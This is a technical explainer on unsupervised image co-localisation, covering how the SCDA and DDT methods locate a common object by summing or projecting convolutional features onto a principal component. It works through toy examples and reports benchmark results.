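# Locating a common object in unlabelled images from the principal components of convolutional features

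## The task, the features and the principal components

Image co-localisation is a computer vision task in which a program is given a set of photographs that all show one kind of object and has to draw a box around that object in each photograph, without example boxes to learn from. In a set of aeroplane photographs, for example, the aeroplane may fill the frame in some and be a small shape behind people and baggage trucks in others. The program receives only the photographs, without the label "aeroplane", and returns one box for each.

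A group around Xiu-Shen Wei at Nanjing University published two simple ways of getting such boxes, with no further training, from a convolutional neural network that others had trained to name the contents of photographs. Inside such a network, every small region of a picture becomes a vector of several hundred numbers. In *Selective Convolutional Descriptor Aggregation for Fine-Grained Image Retrieval*, Wei, Luo and colleagues (2016) introduced SCDA, which adds up the numbers in each vector and keeps the regions with a high total. In *Unsupervised Object Discovery and Co-Localization by Deep Descriptor Transforming*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2017) introduced DDT, which pools the vectors from a whole set of pictures and finds the direction in which they vary most. They found that this direction often separates the common object from its surroundings.

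### Neighbouring tasks

Several tasks resemble co-localisation and differ from it mainly in what a person has to supply. *Co-localization in Real-World Images* (Tang, Joulin and colleagues, 2014) defined co-localisation by comparing it with two older tasks. Co-segmentation also starts from a set of images that share an object, but it outputs the object's outline, pixel by pixel, instead of a box. Weakly supervised localisation outputs boxes, as co-localisation does, but it also needs a label for what each image shows and a set of negative images, which do not contain the object.

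Many aeroplane photographs also contain sky or tarmac, so a program given only positive images has no obvious way to determine that the user wants the aeroplane. A few hundred negative images of empty sky would rule out the sky. Co-localisation uses no negative images, so it needs some prior notion of what objects look like to pick out the aeroplane.

Which object counts as "the common object" in a picture also depends on the other pictures in the set. In *Unsupervised Joint Object Discovery and Segmentation in Internet Images*, Rubinstein, Joulin and colleagues (2013) ran their co-segmentation method on two sets of five pictures. Both sets contained the same photograph of a face and the same photograph of a horse. When the other three pictures showed horses, the method marked the horses as foreground and the face as background; when the other three showed faces, it did the reverse.

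Cho, Kwak and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Object Discovery and Localization in the Wild*, took on a harder problem, in which one collection mixes several classes with some irrelevant pictures and nobody says how many classes there are. They ranked the whole family by supervision: strong for detectors that learn from boxes, weak for weakly supervised localisation, "very weak" for co-localisation and co-segmentation, none for the mixed collection. The usual name for the mixed task is object discovery, and Vo, Pérez and Ponce (2020), in *Toward Unsupervised, Multi-Object Discovery in Large-Scale Image Collections*, treat co-localisation as a narrow case of it. (The names are not stable. The DDT paper uses "unsupervised object discovery" as a synonym for co-localisation.)

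### From a picture to a set of descriptors

A convolutional layer slides a bank of small filters over its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. Its output is a block of $h \times w \times d$ numbers, made up of one sheet of $h$ rows and $w$ columns for each of $d$ filters. Each sheet is the feature map of one channel and shows where in the picture that filter responded. Each of the $h \times w$ positions in the grid is a cell, and the $d$ numbers in a cell form its descriptor, which holds everything the layer has computed about that part of the picture.

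VGG-16, the classification network that Wei and colleagues used for SCDA, turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a block of 7 by 7 by 512 at its last pooling layer (a pooling layer shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood). The block can be read as 512 feature maps of 49 values each, or as 49 descriptors of 512 numbers each, one per grid cell. Each cell corresponds to a patch 32 pixels wide, so an outline drawn on the grid will be coarse. A cell's numbers also depend on pixels well outside its patch, because each layer computes its values from neighbourhoods in the layer before.

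Convolutional layers accept photographs of any size, and larger photographs give more cells. For DDT, Wei and colleagues kept photographs at their original resolution and used a slightly deeper network, VGG-19. They took the features just before its last pooling step, where the grid has twice as many cells in each direction as it does after pooling. Their 171 aeroplane photographs, which averaged 350 by 498 pixels, gave 120,941 descriptors, or about 700 per photograph.

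### Mean, covariance and the leading direction

Pool the descriptors of all the images in the set into one long list $\mathbf{x}_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}_K$, ignoring for now which image and which cell each came from. Their mean is the vector of channel averages:

$$\bar{\mathbf{x}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{x}_k$$

The covariance matrix records how the channels vary around that mean, and how they vary together:

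$$C = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\mathbf{x}_k - \bar{\mathbf{x}})(\mathbf{x}_k - \bar{\mathbf{x}})^\top$$

The covariance matrix has $d$ rows and $d$ columns regardless of the number of images, so it is 512 by 512 for a VGG layer. The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the average product of channel $a$'s deviation from its mean and channel $b$'s deviation from its mean. A positive entry means that the two channels tend to be high in the same cells. The diagonal entries, where $a = b$, are the variances of the individual channels.

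Now choose a direction in this 512-dimensional space, a vector $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1. The projection $\mathbf{u}^\top(\mathbf{x}_k - \bar{\mathbf{x}})$ is a single number, a weighted sum of the channel deviations, and it measures how far the descriptor lies from the mean along $\mathbf{u}$. Averaging the squares of these numbers over the whole list gives the variance along $\mathbf{u}$, which works out to $\mathbf{u}^\top C \mathbf{u}$. Principal component analysis looks for the $\mathbf{u}$ that makes this variance as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero, with the length of $\mathbf{u}$ fixed at 1, leads to the condition

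$$C\mathbf{u} = \lambda \mathbf{u}$$

A vector that satisfies it is an eigenvector of $C$: multiplying by the matrix stretches the vector by a factor $\lambda$, its eigenvalue, without turning it. The variance along an eigenvector equals its eigenvalue, so the best choice is the eigenvector $\boldsymbol{\xi}_1$ with the largest eigenvalue. This is the leading direction. The first principal component of a descriptor is its projection onto that direction:

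$$p = \boldsymbol{\xi}_1^\top (\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}})$$

Placing each $p$ in the cell its descriptor came from gives each image an $h \times w$ grid of numbers, called its score map.

Suppose the features have only two channels, and two cells on an aeroplane have the descriptors (4, 3) and (3, 4), while two cells of sky have (1, 0) and (0, 1). The mean is (2, 2). Both channels have variance 2.5, and their covariance is 2. The leading direction is (1, 1) divided by $\sqrt{2}$, with eigenvalue 4.5 out of a total variance of 5. The aeroplane cells score about +2.1 and the sky cells about −2.1. The remaining direction, (1, −1) divided by $\sqrt{2}$, has variance 0.5 and doesn't separate the two groups, since each has one positive and one negative score.

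This example was constructed to work. Principal component analysis finds the largest variation in the pool whatever its cause, and whether that variation runs between object and background is an empirical question about the features. A smaller problem is that if $\boldsymbol{\xi}_1$ satisfies the eigenvector equation, so does $-\boldsymbol{\xi}_1$, so the algebra alone does not determine which side of zero corresponds to the aeroplane.

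### When a box counts as correct

The standard measure of agreement between two boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Say the true box around an aeroplane is 200 pixels wide and 100 high, and the predicted box has the same size but sits 50 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 150 × 100 = 15,000 square pixels and together cover 25,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the error grows to 100 pixels, the shared area falls to 10,000, the union rises to 30,000, and the IoU drops to 0.33.

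CorLoc, short for correct localisation, is the percentage of images whose predicted box has an IoU above 0.5 with a true box. The box that is 50 pixels off counts as correct and the one that is 100 pixels off does not. If three images out of four pass, CorLoc is 75. In a picture with three aeroplanes, a good box around any one of them is enough, but a single box around all three will usually fail. CorLoc gives no credit for precision beyond the threshold, so Li, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Image Co-localization by Mimicking a Good Detector's Confidence Score Distribution*, also plotted the percentage of correct images at every threshold from 0 to 1. Most papers compare the single figure at 0.5.

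### The test sets

Most of the comparisons use PASCAL VOC 2007 and 2012, two collections of everyday photographs in 20 classes such as aeroplane, bottle, chair, person and sheep. Experimenters leave out images in which annotators marked every object "difficult" or "truncated", so the published scores exclude some of the hardest cases. Vo and colleagues counted 3,550 remaining images for 2007 and 7,838 for 2012. In the co-localisation protocol, the method runs on one class at a time, and the main score is the average over classes. Cho and colleagues counted 49 images with sheep and 1,023 with people in the 2007 set, so each sheep image affects the main 2007 score about twenty times as much as each image of a person.

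How hard the VOC images are depends on what they are compared with. Wei and colleagues stress in the DDT paper that the images contain diverse objects, while Siméoni, Zablocki and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Object Localization in the Era of Self-Supervised ViTs*, describe them as mostly showing a single large object. The counts given by Vo and colleagues help explain both views, since the 2007 subset has just under two annotated objects per image, compared with about seven in a sample from COCO, a later collection of busier scenes.

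Rubinstein and colleagues built the Object Discovery set by querying the Bing search engine for airplanes, cars and horses. The commonly used version has 100 pictures per class, but 18 of the airplane pictures, 11 of the car pictures and 7 of the horse pictures do not show the object. The original annotations are outlines, which Tang and colleagues converted to tight boxes. The score evidently excludes pictures without the object, since the 94.38% that Cho and colleagues report for cars is 84 out of 89. One image therefore changes a class's score by more than a percentage point.

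CUB-200 (in full, CUB200-2011) has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. It is meant for telling similar species apart, so the pictures have an obvious subject, although in most of them the bird's bounding box covers less than half of the image. Wei and colleagues tested SCDA on it with the same 0.5 threshold. Li and colleagues assembled another collection from six ImageNet categories (chipmunk, rhino, stoat, raccoon, rake and wheelchair) that are outside the thousand used to train standard classification networks.

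### What "unsupervised" leaves in

Researchers in this area usually call their methods unsupervised, but two kinds of human labelling remain.

The features depend on human labels, because the VGG networks that produce them were trained on ImageNet, more than a million photographs that people had sorted into a thousand categories. Those labels include no bounding boxes, but training on them rewards a network for responding to whatever distinguishes an airliner from a warplane or one breed of dog from another, which already teaches it something about which parts of a picture are objects. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that these image labels are the only supervisory signal in their method. The six held-out categories of Li and colleagues test whether a method works only on classes the network has seen, but they cannot remove what the network learned about objects in general.

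DDT also relies on someone having grouped the images by category before co-localisation starts, for example by putting the aeroplanes in one folder. Rubinstein and colleagues concede in a footnote that their "unsupervised" method assumes a common visual category in the input. A search engine grouped their images with little effort but some errors. For VOC, the experimenters build the folders from the annotators' class labels. SCDA does not need this grouping because it handles each image separately.

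According to *Unsupervised Object Discovery*, a survey by Villa-Vásquez and Pedersoli (2024), researchers have not agreed on what makes a method unsupervised. The survey adopts the practical rule that a method qualifies if it uses no direct supervision for the specific task it performs. SCDA and DDT qualify because they use no bounding boxes at any stage. They would fail a stricter rule because their network was trained with labels. The self-supervised features reviewed by Siméoni and colleagues remove that dependence.

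### Earlier methods and their candidate boxes

Before SCDA and DDT, most methods for this task chose among candidate boxes. A separate program, called a proposal generator, suggested regions of each image that might contain an object, and the co-localisation method selected one.

Tang and colleagues wrote the selection as an optimisation problem. Every candidate box gets a variable that is 1 if the method selects it and 0 if not; leaving aside the noisy images, the vector $\mathbf{z}$ of these variables should minimise

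$$\mathbf{z}^\top (L + \mu A)\, \mathbf{z} - \lambda\, \mathbf{z}^\top \log \mathbf{m}$$

with exactly one box per image. The matrix $L$ favours selecting boxes that look alike, $A$ favours a selection that a linear classifier could tell apart from the rejected boxes, and $\mathbf{m}$ holds the saliency of each box, a measure of how far it stands out visually within its own picture. Since an exact search over zeros and ones is too expensive, they let the variables take any value between 0 and 1, solved the easier problem, and kept the highest-valued box in each image. A parallel set of variables switches off images that seem not to contain the object, for which the user has to supply a guess at how many images are clean. Joulin, Tang and Fei-Fei, in *Efficient Image and Video Co-localization with Frank-Wolfe Algorithm*, later sped up the computation and extended it to video.

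Cho and colleagues compared regions across images. Each pair of similar-looking regions in two images counts as a vote for a shift in position and scale, and pairs that agree with a shift that has many votes gain confidence, because the parts of one object tend to move together. High confidence often falls on a part, such as a wheel, when the goal is to find the whole bicycle. The method therefore scores each region by its confidence minus the highest confidence of any larger region containing it. This assumes that confidence rises most when a shrinking box first fits the object tightly. On a six-class subset of VOC 2007, CorLoc was 67.7 with this correction and 12.3 without it. Vo and colleagues point out that the program that suggested the regions had learned from human-drawn boxes, although Cho and colleagues present the method as fully unsupervised.

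Li and colleagues trained a detector without labels. They had noticed that a good detector gives high scores to very few of the candidate boxes in an image and scores near zero to the rest. They therefore adjusted a linear scoring function until its normalised scores $p_j$ in each image had low entropy, $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$. With 2,000 candidates, the entropy is about 7.6 when all boxes score equally and zero when one box has a score of 1. This objective was unstable on its own, and detectors trained from different random starts found different parts of the object or the object plus some context. Weighting the scores by objectness, the proposal generator's rating of how likely a box is to hold a whole object, fixed this instability.

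They measured the contribution of each step on VOC 2007. Taking the box with the highest objectness gave a CorLoc of 19.8. Segmenting a heat map of the objectness scores gave 24.7, which matched the 24.6 of Joulin and colleagues without comparing any two images. The learned detector reached 36.5, and adding segmentation raised this to 40.0.

| Method | Candidate boxes per image | Features | Further ingredients |
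|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 10 or 20 | SIFT, a hand-designed description of local texture | saliency map, quadratic program |
| Cho and colleagues | 1,000 to 4,000 | HOG, a hand-designed description of edge directions | matching with 10 neighbouring images, 5 rounds |
| Li and colleagues | up to 2,000 | a fully connected layer of an ImageNet network | objectness scores, gradient descent, graph-cut segmentation |
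| Wei and colleagues, SCDA | none | convolutional descriptors from VGG-16 | a threshold on channel sums |
| Wei and colleagues, DDT | none | convolutional descriptors from VGG-19 | one eigenvector, a threshold at zero |

SCDA and DDT need no proposal generator, saliency map or iterative optimisation, and pass each image through the network only once. They can be simpler partly because the network was trained on ImageNet's million labelled photographs, whereas Tang and colleagues and Cho and colleagues used hand-designed features that don't depend on those labels. Li and colleagues also relied on labels of this kind, so their method is a fairer comparison for SCDA and DDT.

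## Adding up all channels in one image

Wei and colleagues designed SCDA for what they called fine-grained image retrieval, such as using a photograph of a mallard to find other mallards in a database that contains only birds. The task is fine-grained because the species differ in small details, while poses and surroundings vary widely. Comparing whole photographs would partly compare their backgrounds. SCDA therefore finds the bird, which also gives a bounding box, and describes only that part of the picture.

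### Why one channel is not enough

Wei and colleagues sampled feature maps at random from the 512 channels of VGG-16's last pooling layer and found that individual channels did not reliably locate the object. Channel 464 responded to the tail of a pine warbler in one photograph and to the head of a black-capped vireo in another. Channel 274 responded to the head of a German shepherd, but only to background in a photograph of a cockapoo. Channel 19 responded to background in the warbler photograph.

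They explained this with distributed representation, in which a network encodes a concept as a pattern of activity over many channels, and each channel helps encode many concepts. A response from a single channel is therefore weak evidence of anything, but they expected a cell where many channels respond to lie on an object. This rule of thumb comes from example pictures, and its main support is the accuracy of the boxes it produces.

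### The procedure

SCDA starts by adding up all the channels at each cell. If $x_{ij,n}$ is the value of channel $n$ in row $i$ and column $j$, the aggregation map has the entries

$$A_{ij} = \sum_{n=1}^{d} x_{ij,n}$$

VGG-16 sets negative responses to zero before its last pooling layer, so the values in the sum never cancel each other.

The next step is to compute the mean $\bar{a}$ of the aggregation map and keep the cells where $A_{ij} > \bar{a}$. The mean is a suitable threshold here because it needs no tuning, and there are no labels to tune one on.

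The cells that pass often form several patches, covering, for example, a bird, a piece of plant and part of a cloud. A flood-fill algorithm groups touching cells into connected regions, and SCDA keeps only the largest. The smallest upright rectangle around that region is the predicted box.

For retrieval, SCDA uses the region itself rather than the box. It computes the average and the maximum of each channel over the descriptors of the surviving cells, about 40 per picture on CUB-200. Joining the two lists gives a vector of 1,024 numbers for each picture. A search then ranks the pictures in the database by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the query's.

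### A toy image

A small example shows how the threshold behaves. It uses a grid of four rows and five columns and a network with two channels. The top row is sky, the bottom row is grass, and the object fills the two rows between them. Channel 1 responds strongly to grass and moderately to the object, while channel 2 responds only to the object.

| Part of the image | Cells | Descriptor | Sum of channels | Sum minus the mean of 5.5 |
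|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 5 | (0, 0) | 0 | −5.5 |
| Grass | 5 | (6, 0) | 6 | +0.5 |
| Object | 10 | (3, 5) | 8 | +2.5 |

The mean of the sums is (5 × 0 + 5 × 6 + 10 × 8) / 20 = 5.5, so SCDA keeps the grass as well as the object. The largest-region step doesn't remove the grass, because the grass touches the object and the two form one region of 15 cells. The box around them has an IoU of 10/15, or 0.67, with the true box. It would count as correct, although a third of it is grass.

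The grass distorts the retrieval vector more. Averaging over the object alone would give (3, 5), but averaging over all 15 cells gives (4, 3.3). The maximum changes from (3, 5) to (6, 5), and the 6 in channel 1 comes from the grass.

A single channel put the grass above the threshold. SCDA is based on the premise that many channels respond together on an object, but a sum of 6 can come from one strong response or many weak ones, and SCDA treats both cases the same.

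The threshold also depends on what else is in the picture. If grass replaces the sky in the top row, the mean rises to 7 and the grass, still at 6, no longer passes. SCDA will draw a box even in a picture with no object, because some cell always lies above the mean unless all the sums are equal.

### A projection onto a fixed direction

The sum of a descriptor's channels is its product with the all-ones vector $\mathbf{1} = (1, 1, \dots, 1)$. The mean of the aggregation map is the same product applied to $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_I$, the mean descriptor of that one image. SCDA's threshold test is therefore

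$$\mathbf{1}^\top (\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_I) > 0$$

This has the same form as the first principal component, $\boldsymbol{\xi}_1^\top (\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}})$, because both methods subtract a mean and project onto a direction. (Dividing $\mathbf{1}$ by $\sqrt{d}$ would give it length 1 without changing any sign.) SCDA subtracts the mean of one image, while DDT subtracts the mean of the whole image set. SCDA also always projects onto $\mathbf{1}$, whatever the descriptors are, so it locates the object without using a principal component.

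In the earlier example with two aeroplane cells and two sky cells, the leading direction happened to be (1, 1) divided by $\sqrt{2}$, so SCDA would have separated the cells too, with sums of 7 and 1 on either side of a mean of 4. The all-ones direction works less well in the toy image above, because it gives both channels the same positive weight even though channel 1 responds more to the grass than to the object. A direction computed from the descriptors could give such a channel a weight of zero or less.

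SCDA uses a fixed direction, so the sign is not ambiguous, and it doesn't need pictures sorted into folders. But the direction contains no information about which object the user wants. In the DDT paper, Wei and colleagues write that SCDA assumes each picture has one main object and nothing from other categories. They show a bicycle photograph in which SCDA marks the bicycle, a person and a signboard, and a dining-table photograph in which it marks a person. SCDA is therefore poorly suited to the busier pictures in PASCAL VOC.

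### How well the boxes fit

Wei and colleagues tested the boxes on four collections of fine-grained photographs, where the assumption of one main object mostly holds. They scored the boxes as in CorLoc and used Cho and colleagues' matching method as a baseline. They also drew boxes around everything above the mean, without the largest-region step.

| Collection | Cho and colleagues | SCDA | SCDA without the largest-region step | Loss in points |
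|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (birds) | 69.37 | 76.79 | 45.18 | 31.6 |
| Stanford Dogs | 36.23 | 78.86 | 68.67 | 10.2 |
| Aircrafts | 42.11 | 94.91 | 59.83 | 35.1 |
| Cars | 93.05 | 90.96 | 79.36 | 11.6 |

SCDA does far better than the baseline on dogs and aircraft, clearly better on birds, and slightly worse on cars. The baseline, the method of Cho and colleagues, scored low on aircraft because it returned the entire image as its box for many of those pictures, and few true boxes are that large. The comparison doesn't show how much summing channels helps by itself, since the baseline used hand-designed features.

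The losses in the last column depend on the size of the object. If a few stray cells near opposite corners exceed the mean, a box around all the cells above the mean covers nearly the whole image, and its IoU is roughly the fraction of the image that the true box occupies. An object whose true box fills 60% of the image still passes, with an IoU of about 0.6, but one whose box fills only 30% fails. The two collections that lose more than 30 points are Aircrafts and CUB-200, and Wei and colleagues found that most true boxes in both cover less than half the image.

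A good part of SCDA's accuracy on small objects therefore comes from assuming that the object is the largest connected region, not from the channel sums. This assumption fails when the largest region above the mean is background, and keeping the largest region does not remove background that touches the object.

The sums also work better in some networks than in others. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-branch and Multi-scale Attention Learning for Fine-Grained Visual Categorization*, applied the channel sum, the mean threshold and the largest-region step to ResNet-50, a newer and deeper network than VGG-16. With its ImageNet weights unchanged, accuracy on CUB-200 was 65.0%, about 12 points below SCDA with VGG-16. After one iteration of training on the bird species labels it rose to 85.1%. With further training it fell again, to 71.1%, while classification continued to improve. They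 attribute the fall to the network concentrating on the most distinctive part of the bird, which leaves too small a region above the threshold. (Their 85.1% also relies on intersecting the masks of two layers; one layer alone gave 82.2%.)

Sun and Zhu (2022) worked around the same problem in *Learning Consistency from High-quality Pseudo-labels for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*. They averaged the channels of a network trained on class labels, which is the channel sum divided by a constant, and drew a box around the cells above a preset threshold. They then blacked out that box in the photograph, ran the network again to find the next most distinctive region, and merged the two boxes. They used the merged boxes to train a separate network that predicts boxes directly.

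That network drew correct boxes on 87.12% of the CUB-200 test pictures. Sun and Zhu conclude that training boxes can be made without DDT's comparison across images, which an earlier method, PSOL, had used. But their table lists PSOL at 92.54%, with a different network, and their method passed it, at 94.36%, only after further training on the boxes in which a classifier was most confident. Boxes from single images are evidently good enough to start from, but these results don't establish that they are as good as DDT's.

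### Retrieval

Wei and colleagues tested retrieval by using each test photograph as a query and the training photographs as the database. Their main score, top-1 mean average precision, amounts to the percentage of queries whose first returned picture shows the right class. On CUB-200, pooling all the descriptors of the last layer gave 57.54, and pooling only those that SCDA selects gave 59.72. The gain was larger on the other five collections, reaching almost 6 points on Aircrafts (47.37 to 53.26).

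Discarding the background also helped on classes that were not in ImageNet, the network's training set. On 2,120 photographs of moths from 675 such classes, this raised the score from 42.67 to 47.48.

Another test compared SCDA's predicted boxes with hand-drawn ones for image retrieval. With features from the network's last fully connected layer, CUB-200 retrieval scored 39.90 on whole photographs, 45.24 on photographs cropped to SCDA's boxes, and 47.55 on those cropped to the hand-drawn boxes. SCDA's boxes therefore gave about 70% of the improvement that the hand-drawn boxes gave.

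On Cars, SCDA scored 38.24, lower than CroW (44.92) and R-MAC (46.54), two general image retrieval methods that also pool convolutional features. An extended version of SCDA adds descriptors from an earlier layer and from a mirror image of the photograph, which quadruples the vector to 4,096 numbers. On CUB-200, adding the earlier layer left the score at 59.68, and adding the mirror image raised it to 60.65.

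At this last stage, SCDA shortens the vectors with singular value decomposition, which is related to principal component analysis but doesn't subtract the mean first. It takes the pooled vectors of all the pictures, one per picture, and finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the vectors' total squared length each accounts for. Whitening then rescales the coordinates along these directions to equal size, so that weak directions count as much as strong ones in the comparison.

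Cutting the vectors to 512 numbers in this way raised the score from 54.52 to 61.21 on Aircrafts and from 60.65 to 62.13 on CUB-200. It lowered the score from 74.95 to 71.07 on Stanford Dogs and from 88.19 to 85.23 on a collection of cats and dogs, possibly because ImageNet contains many dog breeds, so the strong directions already separated them and whitening gave those directions less weight.

The new dimensions also appear to correspond to attributes a person can name. When Wei and colleagues sorted the pictures by the value of a single dimension, those at the top shared a visible attribute: birds on water, birds with open wings, dogs with brown and white heads, flowers with tiny spots on their petals, aircraft with propellers. Those at the bottom also resembled one another. Wei and colleagues suggest this may explain why SCDA retrieves well. Their evidence is a figure with six pictures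 for each of a few dimensions, and they did not count how many dimensions a person can interpret this way.

### What has replaced SCDA in retrieval

Most later work on fine-grained retrieval uses metric learning, which trains the network on class labels from the collection. This training moves pictures of the same class closer together in the vector space and different classes further apart. The usual test uses half of the classes for training and the other half for searching, and reports Recall@1, the percentage of queries whose nearest neighbour is of the same class. These figures can't be compared with the precision scores above because the classes and the database differ.

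The survey *Fine-Grained Image Analysis with Deep Learning* (2021) includes SCDA as the only unsupervised method in its retrieval comparison. SCDA scored 62.2 on birds and 58.5 on cars, while the best supervised method scored 70.1 and 86.7. SCDA is still used as a baseline. *Adversarial Reconstruction Feedback for Robust Fine-grained Generalization* (2025) reports scores of 57.3 and 48.3 for it with ResNet-50, again lower than with VGG-16.

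Newer pretrained networks have overtaken SCDA on birds even without metric learning. *Hyperbolic Vision Transformers* (2022) includes several networks with no training on the target collection. One is DINO, a transformer that learned from ImageNet photographs without labels. (A transformer divides the picture into patches and updates each patch's vector using all the others.) DINO reached 70.8 on birds, well above SCDA, but only 42.9 on cars, well below it. A similar transformer trained on the larger ImageNet-21k scored 83.1 on birds and 47.8 on cars. The paper tentatively attributes the bird score to the bird classes in that training set.

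| Method | Trained on labels from the collection | Birds | Cars | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCDA, VGG-16 | no | 62.2 | 58.5 | *Fine-Grained Image Analysis with Deep Learning* |
| SCDA, ResNet-50 | no | 57.3 | 48.3 | *Adversarial Reconstruction Feedback for Robust Fine-grained Generalization* |
| ResNet-50 as pretrained | no | 41.2 | 41.4 | *Hyperbolic Vision Transformers* |
| DINO as pretrained | no | 70.8 | 42.9 | *Hyperbolic Vision Transformers* |
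| DINO with metric learning | yes | 80.9 | 89.2 | *Hyperbolic Vision Transformers* |

The highest recent scores come from large pretrained networks trained further on class labels. *Language-driven Fine-grained Retrieval* (2025) replaces class names with descriptive attributes generated by a language model, and reports 87.2 on birds and 91.5 on cars. In *Beyond Scalar Distances* (2026), Bhatnagar, Baiju and Ahuja use a multimodal language model to judge whether two pictures show the same class, and train the image network so that its judgements are correct. They report gains of 3 to 6 points over earlier training methods on the same network.

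Some of this work still selects parts of the picture before comparing. *Region-Aware CLS Token Augmentation for Fine-Grained Image Retrieval* (Bezerra, Trivedy and colleagues, 2026) uses DINOv2, a successor of DINO that produces five summary vectors for each picture as well as a vector for each patch. For each summary vector, the method finds the most similar patch and averages the vectors in the three-by-three block around it. Together, the five summary vectors and five averages give ten vectors per picture, some of which describe a part such as a bird's head or a car's headlight. SCDA instead pools everything above the mean into a single vector. After training on class labels, the ten-vector method scores 87.4 on birds and 90.5 on cars.

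## Finding the direction shared by a set of images

SCDA projects every descriptor onto the same all-ones direction, whatever the images show. DDT instead projects onto the first principal component of the descriptors from the whole image set, so each channel's weight depends on how the channels vary across all the images.

*Deep Descriptor Transforming for Image Co-Localization* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), a conference paper, introduced DDT. A longer paper by Wei and colleagues then added DDT+, a version that uses two layers of the network. The journal version, *Unsupervised object discovery and co-localization by deep descriptor transformation* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), leaves both algorithms unchanged.

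### From the pictures to one direction

DDT first runs every image through VGG-19 and collects the descriptors from just before the final pooling step. Each descriptor corresponds to one cell of the feature map, which covers a patch of the image 16 pixels wide, half the width of the cells in SCDA. DDT then computes the mean $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ and covariance matrix $C$ of the descriptors from all the images together. Both are averages over cells, so larger images have more weight. A 500 by 500 pixel image contributes about four times as many descriptors as a 250 by 250 pixel image.

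Each cell's score is its projection onto the leading direction, $p = \boldsymbol{\xi}_1^\top(\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}})$, and DDT keeps the cells where the score is positive.

Multiplying out the bracket gives $p = \boldsymbol{\xi}_1^\top\mathbf{x} - b$, where $b = \boldsymbol{\xi}_1^\top\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is constant for the whole set. DDT therefore amounts to adding a filter with 512 weights and an offset to the network, and marking the places where its output is positive. The weights come from one eigenvector calculation, without labels or gradient descent.

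SCDA's offset changes with each picture's mean, so nearly every picture has a positive cell. Because DDT's offset is fixed, a picture can have none, which Wei and colleagues take as a sign that the object is missing.

Wei and colleagues reason that a positive score marks something the images have in common, because $\boldsymbol{\xi}_1$ is computed from all of them, and that a negative score marks background or objects that rarely appear. The algebra alone does not guarantee this, since the direction of largest variation may not separate the object from the background.

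Wei and colleagues compare histograms of the values that SCDA and DDT give to cells in the same VOC 2007 pictures. With SCDA, many cells lie above the threshold, which explains why it marks so much of each picture. With DDT, few cells lie above zero and many lie close to the lowest score. The histograms show that DDT is more selective but not whether it selects the right cells, so they also show the selected regions, including a chair picture where DDT fails.

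### The toy image under DDT

The toy image from the discussion of SCDA has five sky cells with the descriptor (0, 0), five grass cells with (6, 0) and ten object cells with (3, 5). Suppose every image in a set has this same mix of cells. The pooled mean and covariance then equal those of the single image.

The mean descriptor is (3, 2.5). Subtracting it leaves (−3, −2.5) for sky, (3, −2.5) for grass and (0, 2.5) for the object. The variance of channel 1 is (5 × 9 + 5 × 9 + 10 × 0) / 20 = 4.5. In channel 2 every cell deviates by 2.5, so the variance is 6.25. The covariance is

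$$\frac{5\times(-3)(-2.5) + 5\times(3)(-2.5) + 10\times(0)(2.5)}{20} = 0$$

because the sky and grass terms cancel. The covariance matrix is therefore diagonal, and its eigenvectors are the two channel axes. Channel 2 has the larger variance, so the leading direction is (0, 1).

| Part of the image | Cells | Descriptor minus the mean | SCDA: sum minus 5.5 | DDT: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 5 | (−3, −2.5) | −5.5 | −2.5 |
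| Grass | 5 | (3, −2.5) | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| Object | 10 | (0, 2.5) | +2.5 | +2.5 |

DDT drops the grass that SCDA kept, and its box fits the object exactly. Channel 1 varies a lot across the pool, but it gets a weight of zero because its variation separates grass from sky, with the object halfway between them.

A modest change to the numbers would make DDT draw its box around the grass instead. If channel 1 responded with 8 to grass and 4 to the object, its variance would be 8 and the covariance would still be zero. The leading direction would become (1, 0), with scores of +4 for grass, −4 for sky and 0 for the object. The object would still be just as distinct in channel 2, but the contrast between grass and sky would now be larger.

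### From the score map to a box

A score map is much smaller than its picture, about 22 by 31 cells for a photograph of 350 by 498 pixels. DDT enlarges it to the size of the picture by nearest-neighbour interpolation, which gives each pixel the score, and therefore the sign, of the cell whose centre is closest.

Bilinear interpolation, a common alternative to nearest-neighbour interpolation, gives pixels between two cell centres a weighted average of the two scores. If a cell scoring +1 is next to one scoring −3 and their centres are 16 pixels apart, the averaged score reaches zero 4 pixels from the centre of the positive cell. The nearest-neighbour method puts the border halfway, at 8 pixels. Bilinear interpolation would therefore shrink weakly positive regions next to strongly negative ones, and the size of the box would depend on the magnitudes of the scores as well as their signs.

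With nearest-neighbour interpolation, thresholding gives the same result before or after enlarging, but the outline is stepped, with blocks about 16 pixels wide.

As in SCDA, DDT then keeps the largest connected region of positive pixels and returns the smallest upright rectangle around it.

Wei and colleagues keep only the largest region to remove small patches of noise. SCDA uses the same step and loses between 10 and 35 points without it. The DDT papers give no matching figures, so it is unclear how much of DDT's accuracy comes from the leading direction alone.

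### Which side of zero is the object

The eigenvector equation does not fix the sign of $\boldsymbol{\xi}_1$. According to *principal component analysis*, a reference page, this ambiguity affects neither the subspace that the components span nor how well they reconstruct the data. Most users of principal components can therefore ignore it, but in DDT the sign determines whether the box surrounds the object or the background.

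In the toy image, the direction (0, −1) would give the object −2.5 and everything else +2.5. The positive cells would form a strip of sky and a strip of grass, neither overlapping the object. In a real photograph, the background usually surrounds the object, so the wrong sign would tend to produce a box around nearly the whole picture. That box still counts as correct when the object fills more than half the frame, so the mistake can go unnoticed in sets of large objects.

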